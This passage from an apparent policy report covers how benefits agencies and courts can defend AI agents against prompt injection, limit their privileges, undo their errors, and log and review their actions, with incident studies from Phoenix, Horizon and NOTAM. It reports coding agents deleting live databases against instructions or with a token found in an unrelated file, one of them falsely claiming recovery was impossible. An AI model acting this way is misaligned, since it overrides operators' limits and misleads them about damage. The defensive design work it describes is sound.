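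Another type of filter compares the page as a person would see it with the text that software extracts from the file. A difference may reveal hidden instructions, but Bush and Gray note that it may also be harmless, because scanned documents often carry an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, and accessible documents contain hidden tags. They advise having a person check any document that shows a difference rather than rejecting it automatically.

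A woman claiming a disability benefit might attach a scanned letter from her doctor. If the scanner added an invisible text layer, an agency filter that strips out all hidden text will remove it. The agent is left with an image it may not be able to read, so it records that the claim has no medical evidence. She sent everything the office asked for, and nobody tells her that software altered her file.

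Visible text can also cause false alarms when ordinary correspondence resembles an attack. A pensioner may ask the office to disregard her last form because it has the wrong date. Someone else may copy a suspicious message into a letter to ask whether the office sent it.

If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag genuine letters. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 letters a year in the earlier example are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will catch 90 hostile letters, miss ten, and flag 999 genuine ones, so about 92% of the flagged letters will be genuine. A clerk can check the four or five letters flagged each working day. Automatic rejection would turn away all 999 genuine letters.

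Two sets of Brazilian guidance, issued about a month apart, differ on what should happen after a filter finds hidden instructions. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), from a research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, suggests that the courts consider removing hidden text automatically. It also offers judges a defensive prompt that instructs their AI tools to report any injection they find and to draft a section that fines the party the maximum amount and refers the case to the bar association and prosecutors.

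The guidance requires a person to check everything the tool writes, and advises judges to question the party before imposing one type of fine. Even so, a false alarm would give a busy judge a fully written condemnation of the party. The prompt also tells the tool to state whether it obeyed the hidden text, but if that text misled the model, its answer is unreliable.

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça takes a more careful approach. It wants courts to keep suspect text away from the model but preserve it, record the document, the page and the technical reason for flagging it, and let a person review it. The court should then note the finding in the case file, where the parties can see it, and leave any penalty to the judge. At a pension office, a clerk would look at the flagged passage, the rest of the claim would go ahead, and the claimant would have a chance to explain.

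Careful screening takes staff time and computing power. The *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026), minutes from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), records that the court already uses some of its AI hardware to analyse prompt injection. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça warns that introducing all of its recommendations at once could cause technical and budget problems, and that courts might then comply only on paper.

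### Training the model and marking the text

Suppliers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions over text in a document that looks like an instruction. This protection comes with the model, so an agency has nothing to install. But the agency cannot see how the protection works, and it has to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Training can also go too far, so that the agent ignores genuine requests in letters from the public.

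Marking identifies for the model which text comes from outside. The software might put tags around a letter, with the office's instructions defining everything between them as material to examine. David C cites Microsoft's finding that such techniques make injection harder. The tags take little effort to add, but they are only text, and the model can still make the wrong prediction. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça asks courts to go further and label each passage with its source, page and visibility.

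This is straightforward for a letter that arrives today but much harder for the twenty-year-old notes field, where separating staff remarks from pasted letters would mean reviewing it case by case. The cautious option is to mark the whole field as untrusted, but it may include a colleague's warning that a claimant has fled a violent partner and that nobody may disclose her address. An agent that gives the field less weight might then overlook that warning. An agency could avoid this by moving such warnings to a separate field that only staff can edit before it connects the agent.

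### Keeping outside text away from the tools

Filters, training and marking make an attack less likely to work. Other designs limit the consequences if the model is misled. In the joint guidance, for example, the agent that reads letters is separate from the program that changes records. How much this helps depends on what passes between the two.

If the reader can return only an account number, an address and a start date, a hostile letter can at worst produce a wrong value in one of those fields. Adding a comments field would weaken the design, because it could carry a sentence from the letter. That does little harm if a conventional program receives the comment, but another agent reading it might follow the injected instructions.

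The Conselho Nacional de Justiça recommends such fixed formats for courts. A summary, for example, would have set fields for the facts, the requests and the points in dispute, preferably with a page reference for each. The council also recommends conventional checks of the model's output. For example, a simple rule can catch a sentence that grants or refuses a request, which a tool that only summarises cases should not produce. Rules work less well against a summary that leaves out the other side's best argument, so the council calls output filters necessary but not sufficient.

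A fixed format can't capture information that doesn't fit its fields. For example, a pensioner may write that she is moving to her daughter's house because her husband has died, and a format with three fields has no place to record the death. The reader needs a way to send such letters to a clerk, and at some offices they could be a large share of the post.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes the permitted flows of data in advance. It would handle a change of address roughly like this:

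1. A first model sees the clerk's request but not the letter. It writes a short program for the whole task: take the new address and date from the letter, enter them in the open case and send a confirmation.
2. A second model reads the letter and extracts the address and the date. It has no tools.
3. Conventional software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the agency's rules for that kind of value.

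The rules might allow an address from a letter to go into the address field of the open case, but forbid using anything from a letter to choose which account to change or where to email case data. A hostile sentence cannot add a step to the task, because the program is already written when the second model reads the letter. This is closer to a parameterised query than any filter is, although the models themselves are as easy to confuse as before.

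The design does not protect against false letters. If someone impersonates a pensioner and asks for a change of address, the system may carry out the request exactly as designed. The agency also has to write the rules, which requires staff who understand what each field in the old system does. The design suits tasks with predictable steps, but an appeal may raise unforeseen points, so a program that a model writes before reading the appeal could leave out most of the work.

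David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a letter from a pensioner whose identity the office has confirmed could do only what she could do through her own online account. If the office has not confirmed the writer's identity, the agent could change nothing. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but an old system with three broad access roles cannot apply it without an interface layer.

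### Limiting the damage when detection fails

If the pension office received 100 hostile letters a year and 2% of them worked, it would have two successful attacks a year on average. A better filter might reduce that to one. Least privilege would not change the number, but it could limit each successful attack to a single open case instead of all 2 million records. David C advises designers to assume that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. If that level of access would be unacceptable, the agent has too many tools for the text it reads.

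Bush and Gray assess the risk of data leaks with a test that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is most dangerous when it has access to sensitive data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. Removing any one of these greatly reduces the risk of a serious leak, even if an injection succeeds. An agency that handles claims can't stop reading text from outsiders, as a business sometimes can, so it has to restrict the agent's access to data or its ability to send information out.

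At the pension office, the agent that reads letters could have access to only one case and no email tool. A conventional program would send a standard confirmation letter, with no free text, to both the old and new addresses, so that a pensioner who had not asked for the change would hear about it.

Some attacks don't need to get data out of the system, however. A claimant who wants a higher award may only need the agent to enter a lower income in the claimant's own case. Limiting the agent to a single case doesn't prevent this, because that is the case the claimant wants to change. The agency therefore needs to check the evidence, for example by requiring that any income figure match a payslip or the tax authority's records before it affects a payment, regardless of what the letter says or how the agent reads it. This rule also catches honest mistakes, and nobody has to decide whether the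 claimant meant to deceive the agent.

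## Undoing what an agent has done

An office with narrow permissions and good checks on evidence will still find wrong entries that its agent made and have to correct them. Engineers use "rollback" for several different remedies, so if a supplier says it can roll back an agent's work, the office needs to know which remedy the supplier means.

### Four operations called rollback

**Cancelling an unfinished transaction** leaves the least to repair. A database can group several changes into a transaction and keep them provisional until a program commits them, or makes them permanent. If a tool changes a pensioner's address but then fails to save the start date, the database can discard both changes. There is little time to cancel, however. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested an MCP tool for a small database and found that it committed each update before returning an answer,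 so a cancel command sent afterwards had no effect.

**Restoring a backup** replaces the current data with a copy from an earlier time. It removes every change since then, including the correct ones.

A **compensating transaction** is a new entry that cancels the effect of an earlier one without erasing it. If an agent wrongly cut a pensioner's award by £15 a week for two weeks, the office restores the award and pays the pensioner £30. The account then shows both the mistake and the correction, which an auditor or a tribunal may need to see.

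**Returning the agent to an earlier version** means restoring its previous model, instructions or tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping old versions so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. This prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct existing ones, and it can fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried it on a simulated robot whose behaviour had drifted after an upgrade, and it succeeded in 79.8% of cases. This result is weak evidence of how often it would work for a pension agent, but it is a good reason to practise the switch beforehand.

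The table shows what the first three can do about four common consequences. Returning the agent to an earlier version reverses none of them.

| | Cancel the transaction | Restore a backup | Enter a compensating transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes, until the money leaves | No | Partly: the office can pay a shortfall or reclaim an excess |
| Letter | Yes, until it goes out | No | Partly: a second letter can correct the first |
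| Missed deadline | No | No | Only if the law allows an extension or a late application |
| Disclosure of data | Yes, until the data leave | No | No: the office can only warn the people affected |

Restoring a backup can make a payment error worse. If the backup was made before a payment went out, the restored data contain no record of that payment, so the system may send it again in the next run.

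Deadlines are easy to overlook because the record is simple to correct. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a pensioner that her appeal is closed, and her one-month deadline to appeal passes. The office can reopen the case in seconds, but it may have no power to accept a late appeal.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever makes the repair must already have permission to write that state back. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An audit log can help with the first condition and still leave the other two unmet.

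They also sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how easily someone could undo each tool's effects. By their draft labels, 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, only 31 are fully restorable and 115 are irreversible. These labels are rough, because when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI system, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were more severe for 67. Much of the disagreement was about assumptions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen the change. An agency would face the same questions about its own tools.

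### Twenty thousand errors and 1.5 million good updates

Suppose an AI agent at a large benefits agency writes 4,000 wrong records a day, and the agency finds out after five days. Meanwhile, clerks, employers and other programs make 300,000 valid changes a day. The agency could restore the backup from before the errors began, or find and correct the errors one by one.

| | Restore the old backup | Correct only the errors |
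|---|---|---|
| Wrong records removed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct updates lost | 1.5 million | None |
| Staff time afterwards | 25,000 hours, at one minute per lost update | About 3,300 hours, at ten minutes per error |

The restoration removes 75 correct updates for every error. If the agency found the problem after one day, it would lose only 300,000 updates, but the ratio would be the same.

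An agency that has kept a copy of every incoming transaction can do better by restoring the backup and rerunning every transaction except the agent's. At 100 a second, rerunning 1.5 million would take a little over four hours. The agency must stop the programs from sending every letter and payment a second time, and must also deal with valid changes that depended on a wrong one. For example, if a clerk refused a claimant extra help because the agent had overstated her income, the rerun will repeat the refusal.

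By the fifth day, several batch runs have also used the wrong records, and restoring the agency's database does not correct the files they sent out. A local council that received one of those files still has the wrong income figure and may send it back to the agency.

Waghmare and Sufi showed on a small scale that undoing an agent's edit can erase good work. In each of eight cases, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later change every time. A second program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left the agent's edit in all eight files. A third program compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. In the four cases where the changes were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the later change. In the four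 where both changes were on the same line, it left the file as it was and referred the decision to a person.

In one database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table along with the row. The database looked the same as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with the starting state would have reported success.

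### Repairing only the wrong records

To repair records selectively, the agency first lists every change the agent made during the five days, then checks whether each field still contains the value the agent wrote. If it does, a program can restore the old value. If someone has changed the field since, the program leaves it alone and sends the case to a clerk. Waghmare and Sufi tested a conditional update of this kind. It restored the right value when other rows had changed in the meantime, and left the row untouched when somebody had already corrected it.

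If people had since edited 5% of the 20,000 records, the program could restore 19,000 and clerks would handle the other 1,000. That assumes the agency knows which changes were wrong. An agent that makes 4,000 wrong changes a day probably makes correct ones too. If it made 10,000 changes a day in all, reversing all of them would also undo 30,000 correct changes. The agency needs some way to tell the wrong changes from the correct ones, such as knowing that the fault affects only one type of letter. Otherwise it must check each change against the document it was based on.

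The repair depends on information that the agency has to save when the agent acts:

- the agent's own identity, not just a shared service account
- the old value and the new one
- the time and the request number, so that the agency can put changes in order and recognise duplicates
- the letter or form that led to the change
- every payment, letter and outgoing file that used the new value.

Many old systems keep only some of the information needed to undo a change, and an agent that updates the database directly may bypass the history file that holds previous addresses. If it does, nobody can restore the address it overwrote. An interface layer can save the old value before making the change. This takes little extra work, and the saved value may be the most useful thing the layer provides after an accident.

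The last item on the list is the hardest to collect, because the old system may not record which inputs a payment was based on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the systems it covers. Most of them cannot trace which decisions and outside effects followed from a bad record, since that requires recording the links as they occur.

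After correcting the records, the agency may also have to correct payments based on the errors. If each of the 20,000 errors reduced an award by £15 and one weekly payment run used the incorrect records, the agency would owe £300,000. It would have to pay this through compensating transactions and write to 20,000 people, some of whom may have missed a rent payment because of the mistake.

### A backup that received the same damage

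In January 2023, the US system that sends pilots NOTAMs, notices of hazards such as a closed runway or a broken navigation aid, failed, and departures halted across the country. The older part of the system ran on 30-year-old software. *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, testimony to a Senate committee, gives the agency's preliminary account.

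In January 2023, contractors unintentionally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the main database and a backup in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system that sends safety notices to pilots. The system became unreliable late on 10 January. The FAA had three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City, and technicians tried switching to one of them. Early the next morning the system seemed to be working again, but the notices still had formatting problems, so managers ordered staff to rebuild the databases. Billy Nolen, the acting FAA administrator, stopped all departures at about 7:15 a.m. and lifted the order at 9:07. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights, according to Alabama Public Radio (2023).

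As a remedy, the FAA added a delay to synchronisation so that bad data in one database could not affect a backup. This strongly implies that the damage had spread to the backup, though Nolen does not say so outright. The FAA also began to require more than one person to be present for work on the database. General Aviation News' *First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul Completed* (2026) reports that the agency shut the old system down in April 2026, when thousands of users moved to a replacement.

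A backup that copies every change immediately protects well against a broken disk because it is always up to date, but it also copies a deletion or a wrong entry within seconds. A delayed copy protects against such mistakes only if somebody notices them before the delay runs out. A one-hour delay would not help the benefits agency that needed five days to discover its agent's errors. The agency would also need a series of older copies, including some made before the errors began.

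### Losing the way back: Phoenix

Sometimes the quickest way to limit the harm is to stop using the new system and return to the old one. This works only if the old system and the people who ran it are still there. In 2016 the Canadian government replaced its 40-year-old pay system, which paid 290,000 public servants, with new software called Phoenix. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) describes how the government left itself no easy way to return to the old system.

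By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It replaced them with 550 positions at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, 460 of them for advisors. Very few of the experienced advisors agreed to move there, according to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (2018). The government had expected each advisor at the centre to handle 200 employees' files under the old system and 400 under Phoenix. In July 2015, before Phoenix arrived, the average was about 150.

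Managers cancelled a pilot of Phoenix in June 2015 because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule. They also removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including retroactive pay. On 11 February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended a gradual launch, with the old system running in parallel in case anything went wrong. Managers did not consider this advice before the first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February. Their contingency plan was less than two weeks old and untested, and all but one of its scenarios kept Phoenix running while staff fixed the problem. Roch Huppé, a senior federal official, later told a parliamentary committee that the government had turned off the old system instead of running both, according to openparliament.ca (2022).

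By June 2017 the government owed C$228 million to 51,000 employees it had underpaid, and 59,000 others owed it C$295 million. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance counted 596,000 outstanding requests in May 2018 and reported that the department had hired almost 1,000 staff to deal with the problems.

Compensating transactions have repaired much of the damage, but very slowly. Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts* reports that, as of December 2025, the government had recovered about C$3.09 billion in overpayments, and about 113,000 employees still owed C$487 million. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found more than 233,000 transactions still in the backlog in September 2025, 66% of them over a year old. CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* reports that the government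 has said it will expand its use of AI to clear the backlog. The remaining cases will probably be hard for any software to resolve, since years of staff effort have not resolved them.

The government plans to run its current and next pay systems in parallel until every department has moved to the new one. In January 2026 it shortened the transition by about three years, partly because running two systems is expensive and complex.

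An agency that connects an agent can lose the staff it would need to work without it. Suppose ten clerks can each process 40 change-of-address letters a day, and the office lays off six of them after an agent takes over the work. If the office later has to switch the agent off, the remaining four clerks can process only 160 of the 400 letters that arrive each day. The backlog then grows by 1,200 letters a week, however quickly technicians restore the old systems.

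### Files with no copy elsewhere

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The government first reported that 647 systems had gone offline and later raised its count to 709. The fire itself destroyed 96 systems. Two weeks later, fewer than a third of the affected systems were running again, and a few were still down after two months.

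For most of these systems, the problem was how long recovery took. But one of the destroyed systems, G-Drive, where officials stored their working documents online, had no backup elsewhere. It held 858 terabytes of files belonging to well over 100,000 officials, and the government said it was too large to copy to another site. Staff had to rebuild what they could from their own computers, emails and printed papers. Documents that had gone through the government's formal approval system survived because that system kept its own copies.

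No agent was involved and nobody had entered wrong data, but the loss shows why a backup has to be out of reach of whatever might destroy the original. Keeping the backup in another building protects it from a fire, but not from an agent whose login can delete both copies, so the backup also needs a separate login that the agent cannot use.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

In two publicly known cases, private companies suffered such deletions. Neither case involved a government system, and the details come mainly from the customers themselves.

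In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his project's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It could do this because it had write access to the live data, and nothing separated that database from the one used for development. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

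The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done lasting damage if Lemkin had believed it. A language model generates answers about recovery the same way it generates any other text, and it may wrongly say that recovery is possible or that it is impossible. Staff should consult the recovery procedure or the database supplier instead.

In April 2026 a coding agent made by Cursor and running on an Anthropic model deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a test system when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data stored at the hosting company, Railway. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database,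 which also erased the backups because Railway kept them with the volume. The newest separate copy was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

Both companies got their data back, but PocketOS could not have done so without its supplier. An agency whose database runs on a machine that its supplier no longer supports may not be able to get such help. The cases are too few to show how often agents delete data, but the PocketOS case confirms the danger, described earlier, of leaving old passwords within an agent's reach.

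### Holding changes back until a check

It is much easier to discard a change before it takes effect than to reverse it afterwards. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system on this principle. At a pension office, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent changes an income figure. Cordon writes the change to a separate working copy. The agent sees the new figure from then on, but nobody else does.
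2. The agent writes a letter to the pensioner. Cordon puts it in an outbox instead of sending it.
3. When the task is finished, Cordon checks all of its changes and messages together, including which documents each of them drew on.
4. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the letter. Otherwise it discards both.

A recovery log records each stage in case the system crashes partway. After a crash, Cordon does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

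Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks, such as one in which an agent reads a log containing a secret key and then prepares a message based on it. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately let an agent's step go wrong, undid it and checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials and left no stray changes. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, passed none with its ordinary restore command and 12 with a more thorough clean-up, which missed some changes to file permissions.

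These are strong results, but the researchers designed the 45 tasks themselves, around dangers that are visible only when several steps are viewed together. If the agent misreads a letter and enters £20 a week instead of £20 a month, Cordon would have no basis for stopping the change, because it is authorised, comes from the right letter and goes to the right account. The prototype also works with files and commands on modern computers, so an agency with a mainframe would have to build the equivalent in an interface layer, perhaps by keeping the agent's entries in a separate queue until shortly before the overnight run.

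Holding an agent's changes before they take effect can give people time to find such errors. If an award is paid weekly, the agency can hold a change until the day before the payment run without delaying the pensioner's money. In the earlier example, however, a one-day delay would have caught only the last 4,000 of the 20,000 errors, because the other 16,000 would have taken effect before anyone noticed. Holding every change for five days would have caught them all, but a pensioner who had just lost her income might then wait too long for help.

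### Undoing steps that have taken effect

Several designs undo changes that have already taken effect by keeping a list of completed steps and reversing them. The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, which proposed the "saga", a long task made up of small transactions, each with a compensating transaction to cancel it. If a step fails, the software cancels the ones completed before it.

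*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that undo agents' actions. In SagaLLM, a language model works out the compensating actions when it plans the task, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent works back through a list of the actions taken. The order matters in benefits work. If an agent replaced an old award with a new one, the undo program has to close the new award before it reopens the old one.

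Letting a model devise the compensating step brings back the problem of undocumented rules. The model may not take into account that reopening an award triggers a fresh fraud check or resets the date of the next review. For common tasks, experienced staff could write these steps in advance and test them on a copy of the system. Waghmare and Sufi found that a documented undo command for Git restored the files in ordinary cases but lost information when the user was halfway through merging two versions. A test that covered only ordinary cases would have missed that loss.

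The agency can also rehearse the repair. Staff could plant 100 wrong entries in a copy of the database, let a normal day's transactions run on top of them, and see how many they can find and correct without losing anything else. The exercise would show whether the log contains enough detail before the agency has to rely on it.

Once information or money has left the agency, software can do little. Chen and colleagues do not claim to reverse such effects. Cordon records what went out and to whom, and leaves compensation to people. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent make restorable changes by itself and report them afterwards, but never letting it take an irreversible action without a person's authorisation. At a pension office, irreversible actions would include sending anyone a claimant's address. If the agent sends a claimant's address to her violent former partner, the office can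 warn her and help her to move, but he will still know where she was living.

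## Monitoring and human approval

Human approval, in which a person decides whether an agent's action may take effect, works only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. If the reviewer misses an error, or nobody reviewed the action, the agency depends on its audit log to find out what happened.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a pensioner complains in November that her award fell by £15 a week in September. An investigator finds that an agent entered her new private pension as £20 a week, although her letter gave it as £20 a month. The investigator still doesn't know why the agent made the mistake. The scanner may have cut off the word "month", the tool's description may have left out the unit, the supplier may have changed the model the week before, or the model may have misread a clear letter. Each cause needs a different repair and may have affected a different group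 of pensioners.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort such causes into three kinds. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, a label that the researchers use without implying that an agent thinks like a person. To tell the causes apart, they want developers and the organisations that use agents to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of each tool. For the pensioner's income, the main items would be these:

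| Item | What it helps to establish | What an old system might hold |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, as the agent received it | Whether the text was unclear, badly scanned or hostile | Nothing, or a reference to a paper file |
| The exact model version, settings and instructions | Whether a recent change caused the error | Nothing |
| The tool call and its result | Whether the model chose the wrong figure or other software altered it | The final transaction |
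| The authority used | Who asked for the change and which login made it | The name of a service account |
| The record before and after | What changed and what to restore | The new value, and sometimes the old one |

The investigator needs both the image of the letter and the text that the scanning software passed to the model, since the two may differ. She also needs to know the model version, because she may want to run the case again. She can't do that if the supplier has withdrawn that version, so an agency should settle continued access in its contract. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the settings that control randomness, because the same model can give different answers to the same letter.

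Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is a useful lead because it may contain the false assumption behind the error. But it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so the letter and the tool call are better evidence.

Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a real request, or had recognised it and complied anyway. Without the logs and the details of Microsoft's repair, outsiders could not judge whether it was adequate.

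Logs must also be kept long enough to investigate errors discovered months later. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which would be too short for a September error discovered in November. Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's access to its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious. A pension office would have to keep its own copy for at least as long as claimants can appeal. Those logs would contain bank details and medical letters, so the office must protect them as carefully as the case files.

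### Where the trail breaks

The agent calls the income tool at 3:14 p.m., and the interface layer puts the change in the queue. At 2 a.m. the batch program applies 6,000 changes from the agent, the call centre and a file transfer, all under one service account and with the same timestamp. The old system keeps a one-line summary with the number of changes accepted, the number rejected and the total effect on weekly payments.

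The office can compare that nightly total with the changes it sent. This usually reveals a lost or duplicated file, but often misses a payment to the wrong person. If the agent confuses two pensioners, so that one award is £15 too low and the other £15 too high, the errors cancel out and the total is still correct.

The request number that prevents duplicates can also restore much of the audit trail. If the old record has a spare reference field, the layer can write the number there, which links the 2 a.m. change to the 3:14 p.m. call and the letter that prompted it. Otherwise, the layer can save copies of the pensioner's record from before and after the run. These are weaker evidence, because if a clerk and the agent both changed her income that day, the copies don't show who made which change.

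Errors are harder to trace when several agents work together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and update records. Each agent keeps only part of the log, so after an error nobody can determine which one caused it. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. They also warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful entries are hard to find, so the office should index them by case.

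### Horizon: trusting the record over the person

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software with no AI agent. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to pay for shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found, in the first volume of its final report, that Horizon sometimes showed losses that did not exist, and that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the launch. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that data from the first version, in use until 2010, was always accurate. It relied on Horizon data to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting.

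The inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands had wrongly been held responsible for losses. Press reports of its figures differ slightly. The Independent reports that about 1,000 people were convicted, while City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives about 1,000 prosecutions, with 50 to 60 people not convicted. The inquiry roughly estimates that 7.5% of defendants were acquitted. The number of convictions is therefore probably between 925 and 1,000.

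People other than subpostmasters could change a branch's accounts. According to the Post Office's internal summary of a 2019 High Court judgment, Fujitsu had wide abilities to edit branch data remotely, under controls the judge found "inadequate". The Post Office could insert transactions only when physically present in a branch. The judge also found a "material risk" that bugs in the first two versions of Horizon could cause shortfalls. A shortfall therefore did not prove that anyone in the branch had taken money, or even made the entry. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has yet to publish its remaining volumes, so the judgment is still the best source on remote access.

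In the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), one expert witness, Dr Worden, counted subpostmasters' inspection of their own accounts among Horizon's most important protections. The other, Mr Coyne, replied that this works only if the person knows which data to trust, and that it depends heavily on already knowing there is a problem. The judge agreed with Mr Coyne and added that Fujitsu and the Post Office had generally not told subpostmasters about known bugs. A subpostmaster might remember a single payment that appeared twice, but other bugs left no such clue.

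The Post Office also sent branches corrections to their accounts. Worden thought this process worked well because 77% of the disputed corrections for Santander, a bank, had been upheld. The judge pointed out that the other 23% should never have been issued, and said he would expect well over 90% to be right. The 23% covers only disputed corrections, so it is not the error rate for all corrections. The Post Office's witnesses said it had not kept the data on upheld complaints needed for a fuller assessment.

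A pension office could repeat the Post Office's mistake by using a figure its own agent entered to accuse a pensioner of hiding income. The office should have to give her copies of her original letter and the log of the change before accusing her. Without them, she would have little chance of proving that the record was wrong.

### Whether US agencies keep adequate logs

The US Office of Management and Budget set detailed logging rules for federal agencies in 2021. Agencies had until August 2023 to reach the advanced level, which meant meeting the requirements for systems of every degree of importance. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) examined 23 civilian agencies and found that three had reached that level, three were at the basic level, and 17 were at the lowest level, "not effective". The three at the advanced level were the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and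 the Department of Agriculture, according to Government Executive (2023).

GAO recommended that 19 agencies implement the rules in full. As of May 2026, all 19 recommendations were still open because no agency had supplied enough evidence to close the one it received. Some agencies may still have made considerable progress, since GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed that the agency meets every requirement.

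On 22 May 2026, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) replaced the 2021 federal logging rules on the grounds that storing vast amounts of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that agencies had also needed new and advanced tools to make sense of the data they collected. GAO will judge the 19 agencies by the new rules.

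The deadlines run from 20 August, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a technical guide, according to Barmettler (2026) in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November. They must reach the first level of the new scale by 18 December, the second by 16 February 2027 and the third by 6 July 2027. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the guide includes a test of whether an agency's logs are usable and timely in practice.

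Vought requires logs that identify the login used and the items it accessed, modified or destroyed. Agencies must timestamp the logs accurately and be able to retrieve them for a year. In the pensioner's case, such a log would identify the service account, the record and the time of the change. The minimum list does not include the letter the agent read, the model version or its instructions, so an agency could comply fully and still be unable to explain the error. The third level also requires logs from only 90% of the hardware and software in a system, so an old component that is hard to connect could be left out.

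An agency can also have logs without using them. The IRS told the Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA (2023), that by September 2023 it had logging in place on 318 of 319 systems and had temporarily removed the last one, a legacy system. A year later, Law360's *Audit Trails For IRS Taxpayer Data Trove Lacking, TIGTA Says* (2024) reported that records of logins to a large taxpayer database were often incomplete.

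The inspectorate has since found problems on a modern system too, a cloud platform that the IRS launched in 2022. FedScoop's *IRS data platform has problems with access controls, watchdog says* reports that the IRS had not fully connected the platform to its system for recording administrators' actions. The platform's team believed that a Treasury security centre was monitoring the accounts, but the IRS could not produce evidence of this. One administrator's account had been used to log in without approved access.

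### Approval before an action, alerts after it

An approval step holds the agent's proposed change until a person accepts or rejects it. An alert system lets the change go ahead and notifies a person if it looks unusual, for instance because the agent has altered far more awards than on a normal day. Approval can prevent harm but delays every case, while an alert avoids the delay but comes too late if a letter has already gone out.

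A batch system narrows the difference between monitoring and approval. If the agent changes an award at 3:14 p.m. and the system applies the change at 2 a.m., a clerk who gets an alert at 4 p.m. can still remove it from the queue. On a system that updates immediately, the clerk would have to correct the award after the change had taken effect.

Having people approve every agent action takes a lot of staff time. If a large benefits agency's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each check takes three minutes, the checks take 1,000 hours a day, or about 143 people working seven hours each. If 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewers catch 90% of those, they stop 180 errors a day and miss 20.

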